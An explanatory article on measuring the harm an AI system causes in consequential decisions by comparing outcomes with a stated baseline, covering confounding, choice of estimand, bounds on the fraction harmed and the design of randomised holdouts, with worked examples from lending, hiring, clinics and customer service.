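# Counterfactual measurement of harm when an AI system mediates consequential decisions

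## What it means to ask what would have happened without the AI

Counterfactual measurement of harm estimates how much worse off people are because an organisation used an AI system in deciding about them. It compares what happened to those people with what would have happened if the organisation had decided another way. Most of the methods come from statisticians and economists, who have long asked the same question about drugs, job training and school reforms. The methods now matter for AI because lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use it in decisions with lasting consequences. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions.

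An AI system mediates a decision when its output can alter what the organisation does with a case. Some systems only produce a score, such as a default risk that a loan officer reads alongside an application. Others recommend an action or make the decision by applying a threshold. An agent carries out many steps, such as talking to the customer, looking up the order and issuing the refund. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, even if another organisation built it. When a person makes the final decision, any harm or benefit depends on how that person responds to the system's output. As Liu and colleagues point out, a tool with perfect predictions changes nothing if the staff ignore it. A weak tool could still help by making decisions more consistent.

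### Accuracy scores and incident counts

Most deployers have accuracy scores, which measure how well the system's predictions match what later happened, and incident counts, which record complaints, errors and breakdowns. Neither shows what would have happened if the deployer had not used the system.

A lender might use a model to refuse applicants above a certain predicted risk. The lender can check the model against the loans it made, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. If a refused applicant would have repaid, and loan officers would have approved her before the model arrived, then the model harmed her. That harm doesn't appear in any error rate, and it appears in an incident log only if she complains. In the lender's records, she looks the same as an applicant whom the officers would also have refused,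 and to whom the model made no difference.

In hiring, the people who lose out may never receive a score. *Better Together* (2025) describes two field experiments at a recruitment platform where a language model interviewed candidates. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of the AI interview passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points on one estimate and 20 on the other (both imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8). That is a good result for the employer, but 75% of the invited candidates never completed the AI interview, and the pass rate excludes them. We can't observe how many of them would have got the job under the old procedure, because that hiring round did not take place.

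Comparing outcomes with and without an AI can show what would have happened without it, and the result may favour the AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a human, a difference that grading the AI's interview transcripts could not have measured. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The firm had randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems.

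In the clinical case, the accuracy score can rise as patients fare worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves the therapy for the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

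Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without therapy. Of the patients with fast tumours, 40% survive with therapy and 20% without. The new rule withholds therapy from patients with fast tumours, which lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. Yet the model's AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of the patients with a poor forecast now die. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with a tie counting as half. A useful model's AUC can fall after deployment. If doctors successfully treat the people it flags for heart attacks, the predicted heart attacks don't occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in the simple setting they analyse, that a model whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after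 deployment has not changed any outcomes.

Customer service supplies a case in which nothing seems to go wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised trial from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised a language-model agent that handled standardised requests, while the others handled every chat themselves. In 35% of the agent's chats neither the monitoring software nor the supervisor stepped in, so an incident log would show them as clean. Yet customers rated those chats 0.858 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that human workers handled. They were about as likely to come back with the same problem within a week, which suggests that the agent solved the problem and that customers disliked how it went about it. (The researchers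 matched these chats on recorded traits, so the figure is less secure than one from the random assignment itself.)

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

An accurate prediction about a person can fail to help them, and Wisconsin's public schools offer a decade of evidence on this. Since 2012 the state has scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their risk of failing to finish high school on time. The scores sort pupils well. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group.

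To learn whether the scores helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk category, who differ in little except the label. The label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be nil. Accurate scores can bring little or no benefit because a school that knows who is likely to drop out still needs a way to keep them there. Perdomo and colleagues add that information about schools and districts alone would have directed help just as effectively, so the results make the extra accuracy of individual scores hard to justify. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) similarly argues that an outreach provider that picks among models on accuracy measures alone will not, in general, pick the one that does most good.

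### The missing outcome

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to data from non-randomised studies. A potential outcome is the result a case would have under a given way of deciding. Y(1) is the result when the AI system takes part, and Y(0) is the result under a stated alternative, called the baseline, such as staff deciding alone. For a borrower, Y might be 1 if she is in arrears after a year and 0 if she is not. The effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0).

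Only one of the two outcomes happens. If the lender used the AI, it can observe Y(1), the applicant's outcome with the AI, but not Y(0), her outcome if the lender had decided without it. Collecting more data about her does not make Y(0) observable.

Average effects are easier to estimate. The average effect across a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean, and this equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The two terms can therefore be estimated from different groups of people, one that the deployer handled with the AI and one that it handled without. In practice, it is hard to find two groups that are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. Choosing which function of the potential outcomes to call harm is a separate decision.

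The notation also assumes that a case's outcome does not depend on how the deployer handles other cases. Deployments can easily violate this assumption. In the Taobao trial, ratings also rose, by 0.091 points, in chats that the agent took no part in. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to workers having more attention to spare for those chats. The chats therefore do not show what ratings would have been without the AI, because the AI had already improved them.

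### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose a company receives 2,000 refund requests, half easy and half hard. It sends most of the easy ones to an AI system and most of the hard ones to staff.

| Handled by | Easy cases (failures) | Hard cases (failures) | All cases (failures) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 (40) | 200 (40) | 1,000 (80) | 8% |
| Staff | 200 (10) | 800 (160) | 1,000 (170) | 17% |

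The AI and the staff both fail on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. If staff had handled the AI's thousand cases, they would also have failed on 80, so using the AI made no difference to the number of failures. The whole nine-point gap, which makes the AI appear twice as good, comes from how the company sorted the requests.

This distortion is called confounding. It occurs when a factor that determines who gets the AI, in this case difficulty, also affects the outcome. Dividing cases by difficulty is common. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes customer support, IT helpdesks and fraud screening as settings where software takes the routine cases and people handle the rest. On Taobao, the agent received only standardised requests, under 6% of all chats.

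Confounding can also hide real damage. Suppose the AI fails on 8% of its 800 easy cases and 25% of its 200 hard ones, and staff would do better on both. The AI fails on 64 + 50 = 114 of its thousand cases. Its failure rate of 11.4% is still lower than the staff's 17%, although it has caused 34 failures that staff would have avoided.

The remedy is to compare similar cases, and the company's sorting rule helps with this. Such a rule is a policy, which maps what is known about a case to an action, possibly with some randomness. Here the action is the choice of who handles the request. In other studies it is the decision itself, such as approving a loan. The propensity is the probability that the policy in force gave to the action it took. An easy case went to the AI with propensity 0.8 and a hard one with propensity 0.2.

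In the original example, dividing each group of failures by its propensity gives 40/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 250 for the AI, an estimate of how many failures it would have had on all 2,000 requests. The same calculation for staff gives 10/0.2 + 160/0.8 = 250. Both failure rates are 12.5%, so this correction removes the false advantage.

The correction depends on two things a deployer may lack. The first is a record of whatever drove the sorting. If a supervisor judged difficulty by the tone of a message and wrote nothing down, nobody can adjust for tone later. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who responds to a person's demeanour, which administrative data don't record.

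The other is overlap, the condition that every action to be evaluated had some chance of being taken in the recorded data. If the company had sent every hard case to staff, the AI's propensity on hard cases would be zero, and the log would contain no information about how the AI performs on them. The estimate would be undefined because it divides by that propensity. This problem arises constantly with automated decisions, since a fixed threshold treats everyone with the same recorded traits the same way.

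### Before and after

Comparing results from before and after the launch has the same problems, even though the same organisation appears on both sides. Suppose the company used only staff last year and failed on 12.5% of requests. This year the AI handles everything, with the same failure rates of 5% on easy requests and 20% on hard ones, but a new returns form has made 70% of requests easy. The overall failure rate drops to 9.5% because more requests are easy. The year now determines whether staff or the AI handles a request, as the routing rule did before, and there is no overlap because no request this year went to staff.

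A trial of a healthcare programme, not an AI system, shows how large the error from a before-and-after comparison can be. In Camden, New Jersey, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients with very high hospital use after discharge. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports that admissions among enrolled patients seemed to fall by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. But the researchers had randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care, and admissions in the usual-care group fell by a similar amount. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group.

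The explanation is regression to the mean. Patients enter such a programme when their illness flares, as J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* explains, and many would have returned to lower use of health care anyway. A risk model that flags people when they are at their worst selects them in the same way, so before-and-after figures will tend to make it look more effective than it is.

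Other changes made at the same time can also be mistaken for the AI's effect. Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026), in *Digital health tools and point solutions*, describe a vendor that takes credit for fewer readmissions among heart patients when the insurer has meanwhile changed its payment rules so that readmissions no longer appear as separate claims. Even so, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds many before-and-after designs among studies of deployed clinical models, and only a handful of trials that randomised clusters of patients or staggered the model's introduction at random.

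### Routes to the missing outcome

Randomisation deals with confounding directly, since a lottery is unrelated to difficulty or illness. But running a new trial each time a developer updates the model is often infeasible, as Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. A phased release can sometimes substitute for a trial. One of the 16 experts whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* observed that companies often release new tools in phases anyway. If the order of release is unrelated to users' characteristics, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group.

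| Route | What stands in for the missing outcome | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | Outcomes of cases or staff that a lottery left without the AI | Power to withhold the system, enough cases, little spillover between groups |
| Logs with known propensities | Recorded outcomes, reweighted to imitate another policy | Some chance in the recorded actions, a stored propensity for each, overlap |
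| Exploration samples | Outcomes of randomly chosen cases that received the revealing decision, such as a loan, whatever their score | Willingness to bear the losses, time for outcomes to arrive |
| Natural experiments | Outcomes of similar cases on the other side of a cut-off or a phased release | Good reason to think the two sides are otherwise alike |
| Replay | Results of running a different system on recorded tasks | Saved inputs and system versions, a realistic response to actions that nobody took at the time |

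## Choosing the comparison and defining harm

Before estimating an AI system's harm, the deployer or auditor has to write down the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. It specifies the cases covered, the two ways of deciding being compared, the outcome and the time period. The result can depend heavily on these choices, above all on the baseline.

Suppose a city office gives emergency grants to tenants who have fallen behind on their rent, and an AI system now decides the applications. The office counts an outcome as good if the tenant still lives in the same home six months after applying. Of 1,000 eligible applicants, 850 have a good outcome. The table gives invented figures for how the same tenants would have fared under five alternatives.

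| Baseline | Good outcomes under the baseline | Difference the AI makes |
|---|---|---|
| No grants at all | 600 | +250 |
| The office's old points rule | 800 | +50 |
| Caseworkers alone, at present staffing | 810 | +40 |
| A newer AI model | 870 | −20 |
| Caseworkers alone, with enough staff for every application | 900 | −50 |

The two figures for caseworkers differ because the present staff could reach only 700 applications in time. Of those 700 tenants, 90% would keep their homes. The other 300 would keep theirs at the no-grant rate of 60%, so the total is 630 + 180 = 810.

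Using the AI saves 50 homes or leads to the loss of 50, depending on the baseline, and none of the rows is wrong. The comparison with no grants mostly measures the value of the grants. If the office is considering a return to the points rule, it needs that rule as its baseline. A council deciding whether to hire more caseworkers needs the last row. A deployer has an incentive to pick a weak baseline, so an auditor should ask what the office would really have done without the AI.

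### Unit, outcome, horizon and welfare

The office also has to decide what to count. If the AI wrongly refuses a tenant who then applies again and succeeds, the office would record one failure in two applications, but none if it counted tenants by their final outcome. If the grant fund is fixed, each grant leaves less for everyone else, so a comparison between individual tenants would miss part of the effect. It may then be better to compare whole districts, each with its own fund.

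How harmful a system appears can depend on which outcome is measured and when. If the Taobao study had measured only repeat contacts, it would have missed the lower ratings customers gave the agent's chats. An AI that pays grants within a day may look excellent after a month, but much less so after a year if many of the tenants it approved could never afford their rent.

Evaluators also have to say whose welfare the outcome measures. The pass rate in *Better Together* was the employer's measure of success, not the candidates'. In lending, repayment measures the lender's interest, which may differ from the applicant's.

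For the tenants, a usable estimand might be "the difference between the AI and the old points rule in the share of eligible applicants still in the same home six months after applying, among everyone who applied in 2026". The office should fix this definition before it sees any results. Five baselines, three outcomes and two horizons already give 30 possible comparisons, and a deployer who has looked at all of them can report the most flattering one.

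### The comparative account of harm

These comparisons are based on a philosophical view called the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm and gives it a mathematical form.

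The omission problem shows why the words "without it" are difficult to apply. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm is incomplete without a default action to serve as the baseline. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that he gets no clubs, so she has only failed to benefit him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so refusing harms him.

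The default can therefore come from what people have a right to, as well as from what would otherwise have happened. If the law gives every tenant the right to a caseworker's decision, the office can't excuse the AI's failures by saying it employs too few caseworkers, even though the row for present staffing accurately describes what would have happened.

Once the default is fixed, let U(1) be a person's welfare with the AI and U(0) her welfare under the baseline. In simplified notation, the definitions are:

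expected harm = E[max(0, U(0) − U(1))]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U(1) − U(0))]

Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count as harm and only gains count as benefit. No one person has both, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average effect, E[U(1) − U(0)]. An average effect of zero can mean that the AI changed nothing, or that it caused a large total benefit to some people and an equally large total harm to others.

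Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 10%, while the first treatment harms nobody. Most people would prefer the first treatment, but a rule based only on survival rates would rank the two equally.

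However, a trial that recorded only survival could not distinguish the two treatments either. We know that one of them kills patients because the example stipulates how it works. Applying the definition requires a causal model that specifies how each person would have fared under both options, which outcome data alone do not supply.

### How many people did the AI harm?

When outcomes are either good or bad, a natural summary is the fraction harmed, which is the share of people who had a bad outcome with the AI but would have had a good one under the baseline. This fraction doesn't measure how much each person lost, so *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the "harm rate", the proportion of people worse off, from the "harm value", the expected size of the loss.

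*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an online service that tests a new design. Half of the users shown the old design click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked from clicking and led everyone else to click. The fraction harmed could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%, and a larger trial would not narrow that range.

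The success rates with and without the AI put an upper limit on the fraction of people it harmed. If p₀ is the probability of a good outcome without the AI and p₁ is the probability with it, the fraction harmed cannot exceed p₀, because everyone harmed would have had a good outcome without the AI. It also cannot exceed 1 − p₁, because they all had a bad outcome with it.

For the lower limit, note that people who do equally well either way contribute equally to p₀ and p₁. The gap p₀ − p₁ is therefore the fraction harmed minus the fraction helped. Since the fraction helped is at least zero, the fraction harmed is at least p₀ − p₁, and it can't be negative. Together:

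max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Under the old points rule 80% of the tenants would have kept their homes, and with the AI 85% did. The share who lost their homes because of the AI is therefore at least max(0, −5%) = 0% and at most min(80%, 15%) = 15%. The data fit the AI saving 50 tenants' homes and causing nobody to lose theirs, but they fit equally well with it saving 200 and causing 150 tenants to lose theirs.

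Splitting the tenants into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half are self-employed and half have regular wages.

| Group | Good outcomes, old rule | Good outcomes, AI | Fraction harmed, lower limit | Fraction harmed, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Regular wages | 70% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 80% | 85% | 5% | 15% |

The overall success rates are the same as before, but the AI must now have harmed at least 5% of the tenants. Success among the self-employed fell by ten points, so at least a tenth of them lost homes they would have kept. The upper limit stays at 15%. It falls only if some groups mostly do well and others mostly do badly, so that p₀ + p₁ is above 100% in some groups and below it in others.

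Kallus extends this from two groups to everything recorded about a person. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities of a good outcome without and with the AI for people with recorded traits x. The limits become:

E[max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X))] ≤ fraction harmed ≤ E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))]

These limits are "sharp", meaning that no method can narrow the interval without more information or further assumptions. The interval shrinks to a single number only when the traits predict the outcome with certainty under one of the two options.

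Kallus applied the method to data from a French trial that compared standard unemployment benefits with counselling from a public or a private provider. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average rate of re-employment within six months, so a government might make the switch, especially if it saved money. When the analysis left out personal traits, the lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero. Including them raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would have kept some people from finding a job within six months. But the traits were only weakly informative, and the ranges for the fraction harmed stayed wide.

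The lower limit is easy to overinterpret. It equals the average loss among the kinds of people who do worse under the change, multiplied by their share of the population, so it detects harm to recognisable groups, such as the self-employed tenants, but not to a scattered minority within a group that gains on average. A table of average effects by group contains the same evidence and is easier to check.

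### Splitting too finely

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, splitting groups further never widens the range of possible harm rates. It also shows that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the sharp limits. With a real sample, though, the estimated range tends to be too narrow. Chance differences between small groups push the lower limit up, because the formula keeps the unfavourable differences and replaces the favourable ones with zero.

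Suppose the AI has no effect on anyone and 80% of tenants keep their homes either way. An analyst splits the data into many groups, each with 50 tenants under the AI and 50 under the old rule. The difference within each group has a standard error of eight percentage points, so the lower limit averages about 3% even though the true value is zero. To guard against this, Liang and Wu choose the groups using separate data or part of the sample, then estimate the limits on the remaining data. An auditor should be suspicious of a lower limit that appears only after someone has tried many subdivisions.

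Further assumptions can also narrow the range. If a tenant's outcome under the AI were independent of her outcome under the old rule, the fraction harmed would be 80% × 15% = 12%. Some analysts assume that people who do well under one option tend to do well under the other, which would make the fraction 12% or less. This is often plausible, since some tenants are more secure than others. But no trial can test it, so Liang and Wu avoid such assumptions. Any single figure for the fraction harmed almost certainly depends on such an assumption.

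### Rankings that go in a circle

Some statisticians think that comparing each person's two outcomes is the wrong way to define harm. They prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average welfare, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) call the interventionist approach in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. A trial can directly measure a treatment's effect on average welfare.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add an argument about consistency. They rank six outcomes for tuberculosis patients from 1, death within a year, to 6, a full cure without side effects. In between, from worse to better, come extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease and a cure with side effects. Their invented trials give these results:

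| Treatment | Outcomes (rank) |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 have latent disease (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have multidrug-resistant disease (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the switch helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics give between a half and two-thirds of patients a better outcome than going untreated. Weak antibiotics work better than strong ones for between a half and two-thirds of patients, but at least two-thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. The doctor's rule allows a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak, which leaves most patients worse off than if they had taken nothing.

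The circle arises because the rule counts a small improvement the same as a large one. Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a utility and choose the treatment with the highest average utility. That always yields a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order. Any order of the three treatments is possible with some choice of utilities, even though the outcomes are always ranked the same way.

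The objection does not apply to a study that compares one AI system with one baseline on a good-or-bad outcome, because the AI then helps more people than it harms exactly when it raises the average outcome. It matters more for a company that upgrades its model every few months and compares each version only with the previous one. Each upgrade might help more customers than it harms, but the current version might still be worse for most customers than the staff the original model replaced.

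*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends comparisons of individual outcomes against the charge that they are incoherent because they can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper shows that the circle appears when the terms of comparison change from one pair of options to the next. If the decision-maker scores every option against the same full set, the ranking cannot be circular. However, the ranking of two options may then depend on a third that nobody intends to choose.

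The remedy is simpler for harm, because a fixed baseline gives every option its own score. If every option is compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds, so the strong ones are less harmful. The company that keeps upgrading can likewise compare each new version with the original baseline as well as with the previous version.

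### Does a harm count for more than a missed benefit?

The dispute about consistency does not settle how much weight to give harm. The principle "first, do no harm" suggests that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Richens and colleagues represent this by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the average outcome, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the average improvement by only 2%. That trade seems well worth making if the model accurately represents how individual patients would have responded to each dose.

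Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how such weights can lead to the worse choice. A player must use one of two revolvers, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7, so the second is better. Suppose we count a life saved by switching from the first to the second as half a life lost. If the two results are independent, the switch saves 1/6 × 6/7 ≈ 14% of players and kills 5/6 × 1/7 ≈ 12% who would have survived. Half of 14% is less than 12%, so under this weighting the player should use the deadlier revolver.

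The rule mistakenly treats the spin of the cylinder as a fixed fact about the player. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose calculating each player's probability of survival before applying the weights. Language models raise the same problem, since their output is usually partly random. Suppose a model gives every tenant an 80% chance of keeping their home, and an office replaces it with an identical copy. If the two draws are independent, 80% × 20% = 16% of tenants would have kept their homes under the original but lose them under the copy. By the definition above, the office has harmed these tenants, even though the replacement didn't change anyone's chances. Comparing each tenant's probabilities under the two models correctly shows zero harm.

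Koch and colleagues reply that the revolver numbers look reasonable in another setting. Suppose that 1/6 of defendants would commit a new offence if a judge released them, and 1/7 if the judge demanded cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents an offence by 14% of defendants and leads another 12% to commit one they otherwise would not have. A judge who worries about the harms of state coercion might fairly choose release. This shows that unequal weights can be defensible, but a judge could reach the same decision by treating detention as bad in itself, without comparing anyone's two outcomes. Koch and colleagues make a stronger objection to the proposal to use probabilities first. Two ways of writing the same weights, equivalent when outcomes are certain, can lead to opposite recommendations when probabilities replace the outcomes.

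Sarvet and Stensrud warn that, when the outcome is death, giving harm extra weight as the counterfactual approach does will in general lead to more deaths than choosing the policy that maximises survival. In their later *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a reply to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, they argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The disagreement is about cases where someone would accept a worse average outcome to harm fewer people.

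Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that a trial can identify the expected value of a criterion that depends on counterfactual outcomes only if the criterion is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. The fraction harmed depends jointly on two outcomes of the same person, so a trial cannot identify it. When there are only two options, any criterion that is such a sum ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility that ignores counterfactual outcomes. An AI evaluation should therefore lead with the average effect, overall and by group, and report the fraction harmed as a range beside it.

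A range can still guide decisions. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) maximise the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm, relative to the current policy, below a chosen limit. Their method first changes the policy for the groups that gain most per unit of worst-case harm, and moves each group straight to the option with the best average outcome for that group. In our example, the office would keep the old rule for self-employed tenants and use the AI for those with regular wages. Then 90% of tenants would keep their homes, up from 85%, and the fraction harmed could be at most 5%. If the office tolerated at most 3%, it could use the AI for a random 60% of the wage earners, and 86% of all tenants would keep their homes.

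### Harm along separate paths

An AI can also harm a person in one way and help her in another. Suppose caseworkers used to phone applicants and refer some of them to debt advice, but phone less often now that the AI makes the decisions. The AI affects a tenant directly through the decision on her grant, and indirectly through the calls she no longer gets. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines a fraction harmed for each path.

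They do this by imagining an intermediate case in which the AI decides but the tenant still gets the calls she would have had without it. The AI harms her on the direct path if she does worse in this case than under the baseline. It harms her on the indirect path if the change in calls then leaves her worse off. The fractions of people harmed on each path need not add up to the fraction harmed overall. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half, but the other path offsets the loss each time, so nobody ends up worse off overall.

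The office can use the total to judge whether tenants are better off with the AI, and the separate paths to decide what to repair. If most of the harm comes from the missing calls, the office could keep the AI and have caseworkers resume phoning. But the paths are harder to measure than the total, because no tenant experiences the intermediate case, even in a randomised trial. Yan and colleagues have to assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the calls and the outcome, and even then they obtain only a range. Caseworkers probably phone the tenants who sound most worried, which would violate the assumption unless someone had recorded the worry.

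Separating the paths also helps with an old puzzle about responsibility. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had stayed at home, so on a simple comparison she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues compute the direct harm by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Since Eve did not actually steal the clubs, Bob would still have them if Alice had not taken them. A company whose screening model wrongly rejects a tenant could similarly argue that it did no harm because a competitor's model would have rejected her too.

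Direct harm is sometimes the wrong measure. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking two, with a marksman who shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and that the marksman did not harm the prisoner. A formula based only on causal structure cannot produce both verdicts, so the study's designer has to choose between total and direct harm, and should do so before seeing the results. A city deciding whether to keep its AI needs the total harm, while an auditor asking whether the screening company wronged the tenant needs the direct harm, with the competitor's behaviour held fixed.

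## Withholding the system from a random share of cases

Once a deployer has fixed the baseline and the outcome, it can run a randomised holdout, in which it handles a random share of cases without the AI. Because random selection removes confounding, any difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain is the effect of the AI.

### Cases, workers or sites

Evaluators can randomise individual cases, the workers who handle them, or whole sites. Randomising cases gives the most precise estimate for a given number of cases, and it works well when the AI deals with each person separately. Jabarian and Henkel could randomise job applications one by one because an AI interview with one applicant does not change how a recruiter interviews the next.

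A tool that advises staff is harder to switch on and off, because staff learn from it. For example, Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a language-model tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient record. The tool checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a rollout to half of Penda's clinicians between January and April 2025. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the signals, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not.

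Penda randomised clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians who had the tool for every other patient would have applied what they learned from it to the patients in between. Trial designers call this contamination, in which the comparison group receives part of the treatment and the measured effect shrinks. Some contamination is still likely when both groups work in the same building. One clinician told the researchers that better notes by AI users had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool.

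Randomising whole sites prevents most of this and also captures effects on shared queues and budgets. But few organisations have enough sites, and sites differ a lot. A sensible rule is to randomise the smallest unit that keeps the AI's effects from spreading between the groups. The deployer should also run a separate lottery within each group of similar units, as Penda did in this rollout by assigning half the clinicians in each clinic to the tool.

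Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for the clinicians without access. The software produced and stored its signals but displayed none of them, so an analyst can look for the effect in the cases where the tool would have displayed a signal. In visits with at least one red signal about the diagnosis, the diagnostic error rate was 31.5% lower with the tool, compared with 16% lower across all visits. The larger figure warrants some caution because clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid red signals, so the visits that still triggered one in their group may have been harder.

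### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose 2.0% of cases fail without the AI, and the deployer wants to be able to detect a fall to 1.5%. Let f₀ and f₁ be the failure rates without and with the AI. With groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₀(1 − f₀) + f₁(1 − f₁)] / (f₀ − f₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual outcomes vary. Here they come to 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344, and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025. The result is about 10,800 cases in each group.

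Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases. Studying common outcomes takes far fewer cases. For example, detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, which is the same proportional fall, takes only about 900 cases per group.

Deployers often prefer to hold out fewer than half of their cases. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect the same fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

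| Share held out | Total cases needed | Cases without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,600 | 10,800 |
| 20% | 36,600 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 66,700 | 6,700 |
| 5% | 128,000 | 6,400 |

A 10% holdout withholds the AI from 4,100 fewer people than an equal split, but needs three times as many cases in total. A 5% holdout nearly doubles that total and withholds the AI from only 300 fewer people than the 10% holdout, so very small holdouts make sense only for organisations with a great many cases.

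Randomising staff raises the numbers further. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new clinician would. The "design effect" is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

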